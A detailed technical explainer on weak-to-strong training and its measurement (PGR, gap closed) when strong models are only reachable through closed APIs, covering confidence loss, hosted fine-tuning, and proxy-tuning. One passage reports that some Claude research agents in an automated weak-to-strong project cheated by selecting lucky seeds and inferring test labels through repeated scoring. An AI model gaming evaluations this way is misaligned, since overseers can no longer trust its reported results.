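# Weak-to-Strong Methods When the Strong Model's Weights Are Closed

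## Weak-to-strong training and how its success is measured

Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a capable AI model on answers from a less capable one, in the hope that the capable model ends up better than its teacher. Researchers study it mostly as a small-scale version of a problem they expect to face later, when people have to supervise AI systems that outperform them. It may also be useful to someone who has a small model that does a task in roughly the right way and wants a bigger model to do it well. The usual methods change the bigger model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. But many companies keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an API that takes in text and returns text, so outsiders cannot apply the usual methods to those models directly.

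Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of that probability, the log-probability, because adding the log-probabilities of a passage's tokens gives the log-probability of the whole passage. Developers first set the model's weights by pretraining it on a huge body of text, which produces a base model that continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller set of examples, shifting the weights slightly with each one to raise the log-probability of the wanted answer. A chat assistant is a base model that has had a lot of fine-tuning.

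### Replacing the human with a small model

Much of that fine-tuning relies on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers the reward model scores highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) examines the case where they cannot. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, for example, no reviewer could reliably judge whether the code is safe to run or does what the user wanted. It is unclear how a model fine-tuned on such a reviewer's verdicts would behave.

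Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on in 2023, so the team used a small model in place of the human and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model. Each experiment had three steps.

1. They fine-tuned a small base model on correct labels for some task, then had it label fresh examples. Its answers are the weak labels. They contain mistakes, and the mistakes cluster where the task is hard for a small model, which makes them worse to learn from than random noise.
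2. They fine-tuned a large base model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, a stand-in for everything the strong model can do on the task.

It isn't obvious that the second step should help, because the training objective rewards the student for copying its supervisor, errors included. It could still help through elicitation, which means getting a model to use a capability it already has. If pretraining has taught the large model to judge whether one sentence implies another, for example, the weak labels only have to indicate which task to do.

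To score the outcome, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (method − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of test questions right, the student trained on its labels gets 78%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels gets 90%, which is the ceiling. The student has recovered 18 of the 30 points between the weak model and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.60. PGR is 0 when the student does only as well as the weak model and 1 when it matches the ceiling.

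The strong and weak models all came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language datasets, including ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. Results varied more on chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move. PGR could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors and fell as the student grew. Results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how companies actually align assistants. On the comparison data OpenAI used for ChatGPT, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

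Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss to the training objective, a term that reinforces the student's confident predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, the figure people quote most often. The same term slightly hurt smaller students, and none of the methods in the study worked in all three settings.

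Some of the gain depends on the student not fully fitting the weak labels, since a student that fitted them perfectly would score a PGR of zero. The team saw early signs of this overfitting. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels, so it doesn't count as a method. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones.

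### Replication and later results

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, reproduced OpenAI's basic result by having a model of half a billion weights (Qwen1.5 0.5B) supervise one of eight billion (Llama 3 8B) on 25 datasets. Four were uninformative because every model scored almost perfectly. PGR was positive on all of the other 21. The confidence loss helped much less than it had for OpenAI. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which isn't statistically significant. EleutherAI pointed out that OpenAI's own curves also show little benefit at these model sizes, so the results don't really conflict. The other modifications EleutherAI tried, such as having the student relabel its own training data or dropping suspicious labels, mostly didn't help. The group suggested that plain training might already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these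 tasks.

That looks too pessimistic as a general rule. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported a PGR of 0.97 on a dataset of chat preferences. The supervisor was a half-billion-weight model from the same Qwen series, and the student was a four-billion-weight base model. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents for 800 hours in total, found the better methods at a cost of about $18,000.

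There is reason to discount the headline number somewhat, because Wen, Qiu and colleagues let the agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the same project). Some agents used this to select lucky random seeds, and some to work out individual test labels. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. The transfer tests, which applied the methods to new datasets, are better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and lowered performance on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

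Results also weaken when the weak model has to label data unlike what it trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) does without a supervisor. Its method searches for a set of labels that a base model can predict from one another and that contains no logical contradictions, then fine-tunes the model on those labels. This matched training on correct labels for judging whether claims are true and whether maths solutions are correct. The method did no better than guessing on a task designed to make it fail, which was to pick the better of two poems when "better" secretly meant that the poem mentioned the sun. So a strong model can do some tasks without a supervisor, but on others it can't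 work out what people want without being told. PGR cannot distinguish these two situations, because it compares the student only with the supervisor and the ceiling.

### The dispute over the baseline

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) argue that beating the weak model is too easy a test. They say weak-to-strong generalization has truly occurred only if the trained model outperforms "a version of the strong model with no weak supervision".

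Their experiments give the objection some support. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, a closed chat model, on maths solutions from each of three much smaller models. With all three supervisors, the fine-tuned model did no better than the original on either school-level word problems or a harder set, and it often did substantially worse. In another test, they fine-tuned the model on answers that a small model had written in the voice of a pirate. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original model listed several, while the fine-tuned model said in pirate dialect that it would help but didn't list any.

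The paper also explains theoretically why this happens. In a simplified regression model, fine-tuning pulls the strong model towards the weak labels while a penalty of strength η holds it near where it started. The expected error is at least a weighted sum that includes the weak model's squared bias, with weight (1/(1+η))², and the original strong model's squared bias, with weight (η/(1+η))². Raising η reduces the first weight but increases the second, so no setting removes both biases. Somerstep and colleagues propose having the strong model rewrite the weak labels before training on them.

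Their criticism of the OpenAI study is slightly too strong, since Burns and colleagues did compare prompting with fine-tuning on seven of their tasks. But the study's headline measure does leave out that comparison.

A second ratio puts it back in. Call the strong model as the provider serves it, with an ordinary prompt and no weak guidance, the untouched strong model. Then:

gap closed = (method − untouched strong model) / (ceiling − untouched strong model)

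Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used a measure of this form in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* to test how much training on easy questions helps with hard ones, with the model's unaided score as the zero point. They usually found values between 70% and 100%, although their easy questions had ordinary labels and no weak model was involved.

The two ratios can disagree completely about the same result. Keep the numbers from before (weak model 60%, method 78%, ceiling 90%) and vary only the score of the untouched strong model:

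| Untouched strong model | Its own PGR | PGR of the method | Gap closed by the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.33 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

In the last row, the method recovers 60% of the gap by the usual measure, but the user would have done better to leave the strong model alone. In general, if P is the method's PGR and u is the untouched model's PGR, the gap closed is (P − u) / (1 − u). As long as the untouched model scores below the ceiling, a method is worth using only when P exceeds u, and readers cannot tell whether it does if a paper reports only P.

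Base models often have a low u. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that even with a highly optimised prompt, base models often did no better than chance on their three benchmarks. In the Anthropic project, such a prompt was one of five baselines tested on the four-billion-weight base model, and most of the five scored a PGR of around 0.2. Researchers developed PGR under roughly the conditions in the top two rows of the table, where the choice of ratio matters little.

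Closed models mostly belong in the bottom row. Their providers have already trained them to follow instructions, so an ordinary prompt may produce a high PGR before any weak model has contributed anything, though how high will vary. On the same three benchmarks, commercial chat models scored far below the self-labelling method of Wen, Ankner and colleagues, so there can be room to improve on the untouched score. Gap closed is the relevant measure for deciding whether to attach a small model to a closed one.

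### Why keep PGR

PGR still measures how far a student can get beyond a supervisor of a given quality, which was Burns and colleagues' original question. In some settings it is also the only ratio available. In the conference version of their paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a small classifier built on top of DINO, a vision model pretrained without labels. DINO can't be prompted, so there is no score for the untouched model to compare with. PGR was between about 40% and 60%.

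That experiment also addresses the worry that an untouched model may do well on public benchmarks with a bare prompt because they resemble web material it saw in pretraining. The OpenAI team conjectured that this inflates prompting scores more than fine-tuning scores. If so, a method that fails to beat the untouched model on a familiar benchmark might still help on a task where the model has the ability but a prompt doesn't bring it out. The conjecture seems plausible, but the team left testing it to future work. The untouched model's score also depends on the prompt's wording, which gives anyone promoting a method a reason not to try very hard to find a good prompt for the baseline.

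A third comparison matters when a few correct labels are available. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) divides the error of the strong model fine-tuned directly on those labels by the error of the weak-to-strong model. If this ratio is below 1, training the strong model directly on the correct labels would have taken less work and produced a lower error.

All of these ratios should be read with care when the denominator is small. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on weak preference labels and got PGRs of 1,537.5% in one case and −1,315.4% in another. This happens when the weak model and the ceiling score almost the same, so that a gain or loss of a point or two is much larger than the gap between them. Gap closed has the same problem when the untouched model is already near its ceiling, as the best closed models often will be on standard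 tests. Papers should therefore report the raw scores alongside either ratio. Sometimes only the raw scores are available, because measuring a ceiling requires fine-tuning the strong model on correct labels, which not every provider allows.

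## What the training needs from the strong model, and what closed APIs provide

Fine-tuning on weak labels requires the same access as fine-tuning on correct ones, so a provider that prevents anyone from measuring the ceiling also rules out the basic weak-to-strong method. At each training step, the program runs the strong model on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get further from the labels. It then works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which shows which way to move each weight to reduce the loss. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights and all the intermediate values from running it.

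Fine-tuning methods that train fewer parameters don't avoid this. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them, but the gradient for those matrices still has to pass through the frozen network (Sayana, Todi and Jash, 2026, *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*).

### How the training methods use the strong model

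For most of their tasks, Burns and colleagues also changed the model's structure. They turned all 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions, then replaced the model's last layer, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, with a layer that has two outputs. The weak labels were probabilities, so if the weak model gave "yes" a 30% probability, the label was 0.3 rather than "no".

For reward modelling, the new layer produced a single score for each answer. The difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that people prefer the second. If the second answer scores one point higher, that probability is 0.73.

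The chess task required no new layer because the student read the moves so far as text and learned to write the move the weak model had chosen. Ordinary training on text examples was enough. The team also tried bootstrapping on chess, in which the weak model trains a slightly larger model, which labels data for a larger one, and so on up to the strong model. With two intermediate models, PGR rose, especially for the larger students. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Bootstrapping requires training access to every model in the chain except the first supervisor.

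Generative fine-tuning helped on reward modelling, where the results had been worst. Before showing the student any weak labels, the team trained it to continue ChatGPT conversations, both good and bad, with the human ratings removed. They thought a base model might not readily represent what makes one reply better than another, and that training on relevant text might bring this out. PGR improved by roughly 10–20%, even though the model that set the ceiling got the same extra training. The method needs gradients, but it uses the ordinary next-token prediction loss.

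Linear probes need less access than fine-tuning. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and it leaves the model unchanged. Burns and colleagues used probes to test how fine-tuning on weak labels changed the strong model. A probe trained on correct labels scored 72% on the base model, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels scored 82%. After the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels only, the same kind of probe scored 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations. Repeating this test requires access to activations, which an API that returns only text does not provide.

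### The confidence loss

The confidence loss, which gave the OpenAI study its best-known result, needs control over the loss itself. For a yes-or-no question x, Burns and colleagues define it as:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the student's current probability of "yes" and f_w(x) is the weak label. CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which is smallest when the prediction equals the target. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's own answer hardened to a flat yes or no: 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. The two terms combine into a single cross-entropy with a blended target:

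target = (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x)

Suppose the weak label is 0.3, the student predicts 0.6, which hardens to 1, and α is 0.5. The target is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Training on the weak label alone would lower the student's prediction towards 0.3, but the confidence loss raises it towards 0.65. The weak label still has some influence, since the target would be 1 without it.

The team raised α from 0 over the first fifth of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They reset t for every batch so that exactly half the examples fell above it. An answer of 0.6 can therefore harden to 1 or to 0, depending on the other examples in the batch. Setting t this way assumes that about half the true answers are "yes", which held for these datasets because the team had balanced them. They say it is practical only when a task has few possible answers.

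For the same example, with its weak label fixed at 0.3, the target can take all of these values:

| Point in training | α | Student's answer hardens to | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.30 |
| One tenth of the way through | 0.25 | 1 | 0.475 |
| After the first fifth | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| After the first fifth | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |

Uploading a file of text examples can't reproduce the method, because the confidence loss's target at each step depends on what the student predicts at that step, and the customer has to finish the file before training starts. A file would work if the targets were fixed. To approximate a weak label of 0.3, for example, the customer could upload ten copies of the question, three answered "yes" and seven answered "no", and the average loss would be the same.

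A customer could approximate the original method in rounds by fine-tuning the student, reading its probabilities for all the training questions, computing new targets, and fine-tuning again on a new file. This would update the targets once per job, whereas the original updates them at every batch, and each round would require a full training run. Somerstep and colleagues, who could not train GPT models with a custom loss, used a simpler substitute with a fixed dataset.

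### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

*BBOX-ADAPTER* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods for adapting language models by the access they need. White-box access means having the model's weights, and with them its activations and gradients. Grey-box access means seeing the model's token probabilities but not its weights. Black-box access means seeing only the generated text.

*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses "black-box" more loosely, for any method that works without the weights. Its method needs the large model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, so it is grey-box by the stricter definition. A paper with "black-box" in its title may therefore depend on numbers that a commercial model's provider doesn't release.

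Grey-box access can also provide more or less information. An experiment on an open model can use the probability of every token in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands or more, while an API may return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

### What the APIs allow in late 2026

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes two grey-box features. A developer can request the log-probability of each token in the reply and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The developer can also use logit bias to add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before the model picks one. Adding 1 multiplies a token's odds relative to any other token by about 2.7, while adding 100 more or less forces the model to pick it. OpenAI warns that support for these settings varies by model, particularly among the newer reasoning models.

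Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and a "reasoning effort" setting controls how much. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for log-probabilities unless the effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two never return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also rules out log-probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, and adds that developers can't change its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are. These rules are for GPT-6 and GPT-6.1; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

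Grey-box methods remain possible on some current OpenAI models, but only with reasoning turned off. Suppose a model scores 70% without reasoning and 85% with it, and guidance from a small model raises the 70% to 78%. The user would still do better to drop the guidance and turn reasoning back on. A fair test of a grey-box method should therefore compare it with the strong model alone at its best available setting, and preferably with the best model the provider sells.

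Some methods have the strong model write several partial answers, have a small model judge them, and then have the strong model continue the best one. OpenAI's older completions interface suited this well because it continued whatever text it received. GPT-6 Astra doesn't support that interface, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A developer can still put the unfinished answer in the conversation and ask the model to carry on, but the model starts a new reply, which may restate or revise what came before. OpenAI also scheduled babbage-002 and davinci-002, two base models that used the old interface, to shut down in September 2026.

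Anthropic used to let developers write the opening of Claude's reply for Claude to continue. It dropped this feature with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and at that time its API did not return log-probabilities either. Google ended tuning through its Gemini API in 2025 but kept offering it through its cloud platform, Vertex AI.

On the strongest models, the main remaining option is to put the training examples in a long prompt. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 input tokens, enough for about 4,600 weak-labelled examples of 200 tokens each. At OpenAI's prices, a prompt that long costs about $18 per call, or $1.84 if the provider has recently processed the same text and can reuse that work. For methods that choose among several answers, the chat API can return up to 128 replies to a single prompt on models that support this, and OpenAI charges for the tokens in every reply.

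### Why providers restrict log-probabilities

One known reason is that log-probabilities can reveal some of the weights, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed. A language model's last layer turns an internal list of perhaps a few thousand numbers into a much longer list, with one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The long lists can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as the short list has entries. An outsider who collects enough of the long lists can work out the size of the short list and then recover the last layer, up to a change of coordinates.

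"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. The APIs returned log-probabilities for only the top few tokens, but the attack used logit bias to raise any chosen token into that group. It did not recover the other layers. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

This may not be why GPT-6 Astra lacks log-probabilities. OpenAI lists the restriction in its release notes without explaining it, but some models still offer log-probabilities when reasoning is turned off, which suggests that reasoning has something to do with it. Log-probabilities would also be less informative on a reasoning model. If the reasoning leads to "yes", the model may give that token a probability near 1 in its final answer, even if the reasoning in another run would have led to "no".

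### Hosted fine-tuning

Hosted fine-tuning is a partial exception. The provider trains the model on examples the customer uploads, then serves the result without releasing the weights. This changes the strong model, so some weak-to-strong training is possible. Somerstep and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini this way.

The customer has to use one of the provider's own training methods. OpenAI's *Model optimization* describes three for text:

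- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the uploaded answers. It works with GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano.
- Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers and trains the model to favour the one marked as better. It works with the same three models.
- Reinforcement fine-tuning has the model write its own answers, scores them with a grader the customer defines, and reinforces the reasoning behind the high-scoring ones. It works only with o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025.

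The experiments by Burns and colleagues match these methods to varying degrees:

| Weak-to-strong method | Closest hosted equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the weak model's text answers, as in chess | Supervised fine-tuning | Little |
| Training on weak probabilities | Supervised fine-tuning with repeated examples | The two-output layer |
| Confidence loss | Repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning | Targets that change at every batch |
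| Reward modelling on weak preferences | Direct preference optimization | A model that scores answers; this trains one that writes them |
| Generative fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning on unrated conversations | The scoring layer for the next stage |
| Bootstrapping | A chain of hosted jobs | Access to models of the right sizes |
| Linear probes | None | Activations |

Reinforcement fine-tuning is the only one of the three whose training signal responds to what the student currently writes. A weak model could in principle supply the grades, but this wouldn't reproduce the confidence loss either. The grader would see the student's written answer without the probability behind it, and it would also need to know how the student's other answers in the batch compared.

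Sun and colleagues also criticize hosted fine-tuning because customers can adjust only a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data, and often don't know which layers the provider is training. Customers must also hand over their data, which may be unacceptable for medical records. The limited information about training is a particular problem for weak-to-strong research, because a researcher who sees a poor final score needs to know whether the student did better earlier in training.

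OpenAI is now closing the service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable:

| Date | Who loses the ability to start new training jobs |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organizations that had never run fine-tuning |
| 2 July 2026 | Organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI scheduled two of those base models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, to shut down on 23 October 2026. The notice gives no reason for ending the fine-tuning service. GPT-6 Astra doesn't support fine-tuning, so even customers who still have access can train only much older models.

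Microsoft also offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its own cloud. In May 2026, it listed GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. It offered reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 only in a private preview.

Sayana and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the lack of weight access makes traditional fine-tuning of proprietary models impossible. This was slightly too strong, since customers could still pay a provider to do the training. But it is nearly true for an ordinary customer using OpenAI's newest models.

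### Who the restrictions affect

A model's developer has its weights and can use any of these methods, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with their own models. Closed APIs therefore won't prevent developers from using weak-to-strong training if it turns out to be a good way to align future models.

The restrictions do limit everyone else. For academic researchers, experiments on closed models can become impossible to repeat. Somerstep and colleagues used the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. OpenAI scheduled that version to shut down in October 2026, along with the models customers had fine-tuned from GPT-3.5-Turbo. After that, a researcher who doubts the findings could rerun the code only on a different model.

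An outside auditor may want to know whether a model can do something dangerous. If the model fails when prompted, either it lacks the ability or the prompt didn't bring it out. Fine-tuning on even a few examples would help tell these apart. An auditor with only text access can try more prompts, but repeated failures are weaker evidence of inability than a failed attempt at fine-tuning. Auditors could be given special access, which seems better than trying to make up for its absence with prompts.

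Closed weights also limit companies that build products on these models. For example, a hospital may have a small model, trained on its own records, that handles a task the way its doctors want, and may want to combine it with a stronger commercial model. It can't retrain the commercial model, and it may not be allowed to upload the records.

For much of the research, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the better choice. They let researchers use custom losses, study activations and save the student at every stage of training, and this access was enough for EleutherAI's replication. Researchers studying how students generalize from weak labels in general have little reason to work through an API.

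One complication is that the confidence loss helped most when the gap between student and supervisor was larger than any EleutherAI tested. Researchers can use open models to settle what happens at those gaps only if someone pays to train large ones.

The reply doesn't work for auditors, because they can't establish what a particular closed model can do by studying an open one. For a company with a product, whether the reply works depends on the scores. If the closed model gets 80% on the task with an ordinary prompt, an open model trained on weak labels has to beat 80% to be the better choice on accuracy. Sometimes it will, particularly on narrow tasks, and then the company doesn't need the closed model. Papers on guiding closed models should include this comparison more often, since anyone able to train a small guide may also be able to train a medium-sized open model to do the whole job.

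### Changing the system around the model

Without hosted fine-tuning, outsiders cannot change the strong model itself. They can change its input text, choose among its answers, rewrite those answers, or adjust the token probabilities where the API allows it.

The adapter built by Sun and colleagues is a simple example. It is a small model, with 0.1 to 0.3 billion weights, that scores candidate answers from the large one. If p(y|x) is the probability that the large model gives answer y to question x, and g(x, y) is the adapter's score, the combined system aims to produce answers with probability proportional to

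p(y|x) · exp(g(x, y))

The large model proposes several next sentences, the adapter keeps the best, and the process repeats. Only the adapter, g, is trained. The team reports gains of up to 6.77% over the unadapted models, at about one thirty-first of the training cost of hosted fine-tuning. The adapter learned from correct answers or from the judgements of a strong model such as GPT-4, so the supervision wasn't necessarily weak.

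The formula also shows that if the large model almost never produces the right answer, p(y|x) is close to zero and an adapter that chooses among outputs will rarely have a chance to pick it. If the answer turns up once in a thousand attempts, 128 samples have only a 12% chance of including it. Fine-tuning can make the large model more likely to produce that answer.

Changing the prompt can also raise the strong model's accuracy. Sayana and colleagues trained a small Gemini model to write instructions for a larger one, without changing the larger model's weights. On logic puzzles about who is lying, the larger model's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 90.1%, although the test set had fewer than 50 questions. This is evidence that better prompts can elicit much better performance from an unchanged model. It doesn't show that weak supervision is enough to find those prompts, because the small model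 learned from correct answers.

An improvement of this kind belongs to the combined system, so anyone who calls the API without the added parts gets the original model and its faults. The added parts also have to run on every request, whereas fine-tuning is mostly an upfront expense. They may stop working well when the provider changes the underlying model. OpenAI regularly updates the model behind its "chat-latest" name, so a small model tuned to correct one version's mistakes may make corrections the next version doesn't need.

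## Proxy-tuning, which shifts the closed model's word probabilities

Proxy-tuning adjusts the probability the strong model gives to each possible next token, without changing the model's weights. It calculates the adjustment by comparing a small model before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning made the small model twice as likely to choose some token, proxy-tuning doubles that token's probability in the strong model and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) named the method and ran its best-known experiments in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. The method works with grey-box access, but it needs the strong model's probabilities at every position in the answer.

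### The formula

At each position, the method computes a new list of logits:

s_combined = s_strong + (s_tuned − s_untuned)

Here s_strong comes from the strong model, and the other two lists come from the tuned and untuned versions of the small one. All three models receive the same preceding text. Adding logits has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, so the formula multiplies each of the strong model's probabilities by the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the untuned model's.

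*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Here is a version with invented probabilities and a vocabulary of three tokens. "Paris" is correct, "Boston" is wrong, and "1955" is the year he was born, which doesn't answer the question.

| Token | Strong model | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Tuned ÷ untuned | Strong × ratio | Rescaled |
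|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.675 | 0.79 |
| Boston | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| 1955 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0.06 |

On its own, the strong model would most likely answer "1955", because it hasn't learned to give people what they ask for. The tuned small model answers with a place, as the user wanted, but it picks the wrong one. The combination answers "Paris" with a probability of 79%.

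This works because the small model's ignorance about the city is the same before and after fine-tuning, so it mostly cancels out. But errors that the small model picks up during fine-tuning carry over to the combination. If flawed labels had taught it to give "Boston" a probability of 90% and "Paris" 5%, the combination would answer "Boston" 64% of the time. The experiments below provide little evidence about such errors, because the small models mostly learned from correct answers or human feedback.

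### Two origins

The formula first appeared as a way to control the tone of generated text. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one small model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones, then added the difference between them to the logits of a larger model. They multiplied the difference by a strength setting, α:

s_combined = s_strong + α · (s_harmless − s_toxic)

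The method was also tested on GPT-3 Ada, a closed OpenAI model whose API then returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Guidance reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic from 52% to 11%. In tests on GPT-2, about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics card were enough to match the best competing method.

Mitchell and colleagues reached the formula with a general argument about fine-tuning, and called their version emulated fine-tuning. They treat fine-tuning as a search for the model π that maximizes an expected reward r while staying close to the original model:

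maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_original)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets how heavily to penalize the distance. This problem has a known solution:

π(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) · π_original(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to x sum to 1. The equation also works in reverse. Given any model before and after fine-tuning, one can recover a reward function that would have produced the change, namely β times the logarithm of the tuned probability divided by the original one. Emulated fine-tuning takes this reward from a small pair and applies it to a large base model:

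π_combined(y|x) ∝ π_large(y|x) · π_small tuned(y|x) / π_small untuned(y|x)

This has the same form as the adapter formula of Sun and colleagues, but g is now the difference in log-probability between the two small models, so nobody has to train a separate scorer.

The exact formula applies to whole answers, but computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, so the practical version rescales the probabilities at each token instead. The argument also doesn't establish that a large model would have learned the same reward as the small one, so that has to be tested.

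Mitchell and colleagues tested it on three families of open models, using 256 prompts from each of two datasets. They scored the small tuned model as 0 and the large tuned model as 1, so their measure is a PGR. The combination recovered nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy and less of the gap in helpfulness. GPT-4 graded the answers, and its grades were noisy. On 100 answers, it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained a factual error. The researchers rechecked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

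### The Llama 2 experiments

Liu and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. The models are now several generations old, but their open weights let the team measure the ceiling as well as the untouched score. The team treated the base models with 13 billion and 70 billion weights as if they were closed, and guided them with a pair of 7-billion-weight models. In the first set of tests, the pair was Meta's chat model and the base model it was tuned from.

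Across five measures, proxy-tuning closed an average of 91% of the gap between the untouched 13-billion-weight model and Meta's chat version of it, and 88% for the 70-billion-weight model. The team also used a pair with extra training on code and pairs they had fine-tuned on a single task. The table gives scores for the 70-billion-weight model, with both ratios recomputed from the published results.

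| Test and type of tuning | Small tuned | Untouched strong | Proxy-tuned | Ceiling | Gap closed | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended requests), chat | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions, multiple choice), chat | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| GSM (school maths problems), chat | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
| GSM, single task | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% | 49% |
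| TriviaQA (trivia), single task | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | 95% |
| CodexEval (writing Python functions), code | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% | 9% |
| DS-1000 (data-science programming), code | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% | −21% |

Proxy-tuning closes an average of 88% of the gap, but the small chat model alone closes about 76% on the same five measures. Using the small model without the 70-billion-weight model would therefore give most of the benefit.

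PGR is the more useful ratio here because the untouched models are base models that mostly fail to answer the question at all, so almost any instruction-following model looks good by comparison.

On the maths problems with the chat pair, for example, proxy-tuning closed 53% of the gap but recovered only 31% of the distance between the small tuned model and the ceiling (the PGR). It did worse on code. For the 13-billion-weight model, PGR on CodexEval was about −33%, because the combination scored 65.7, below the small code model's own score of 68.9.

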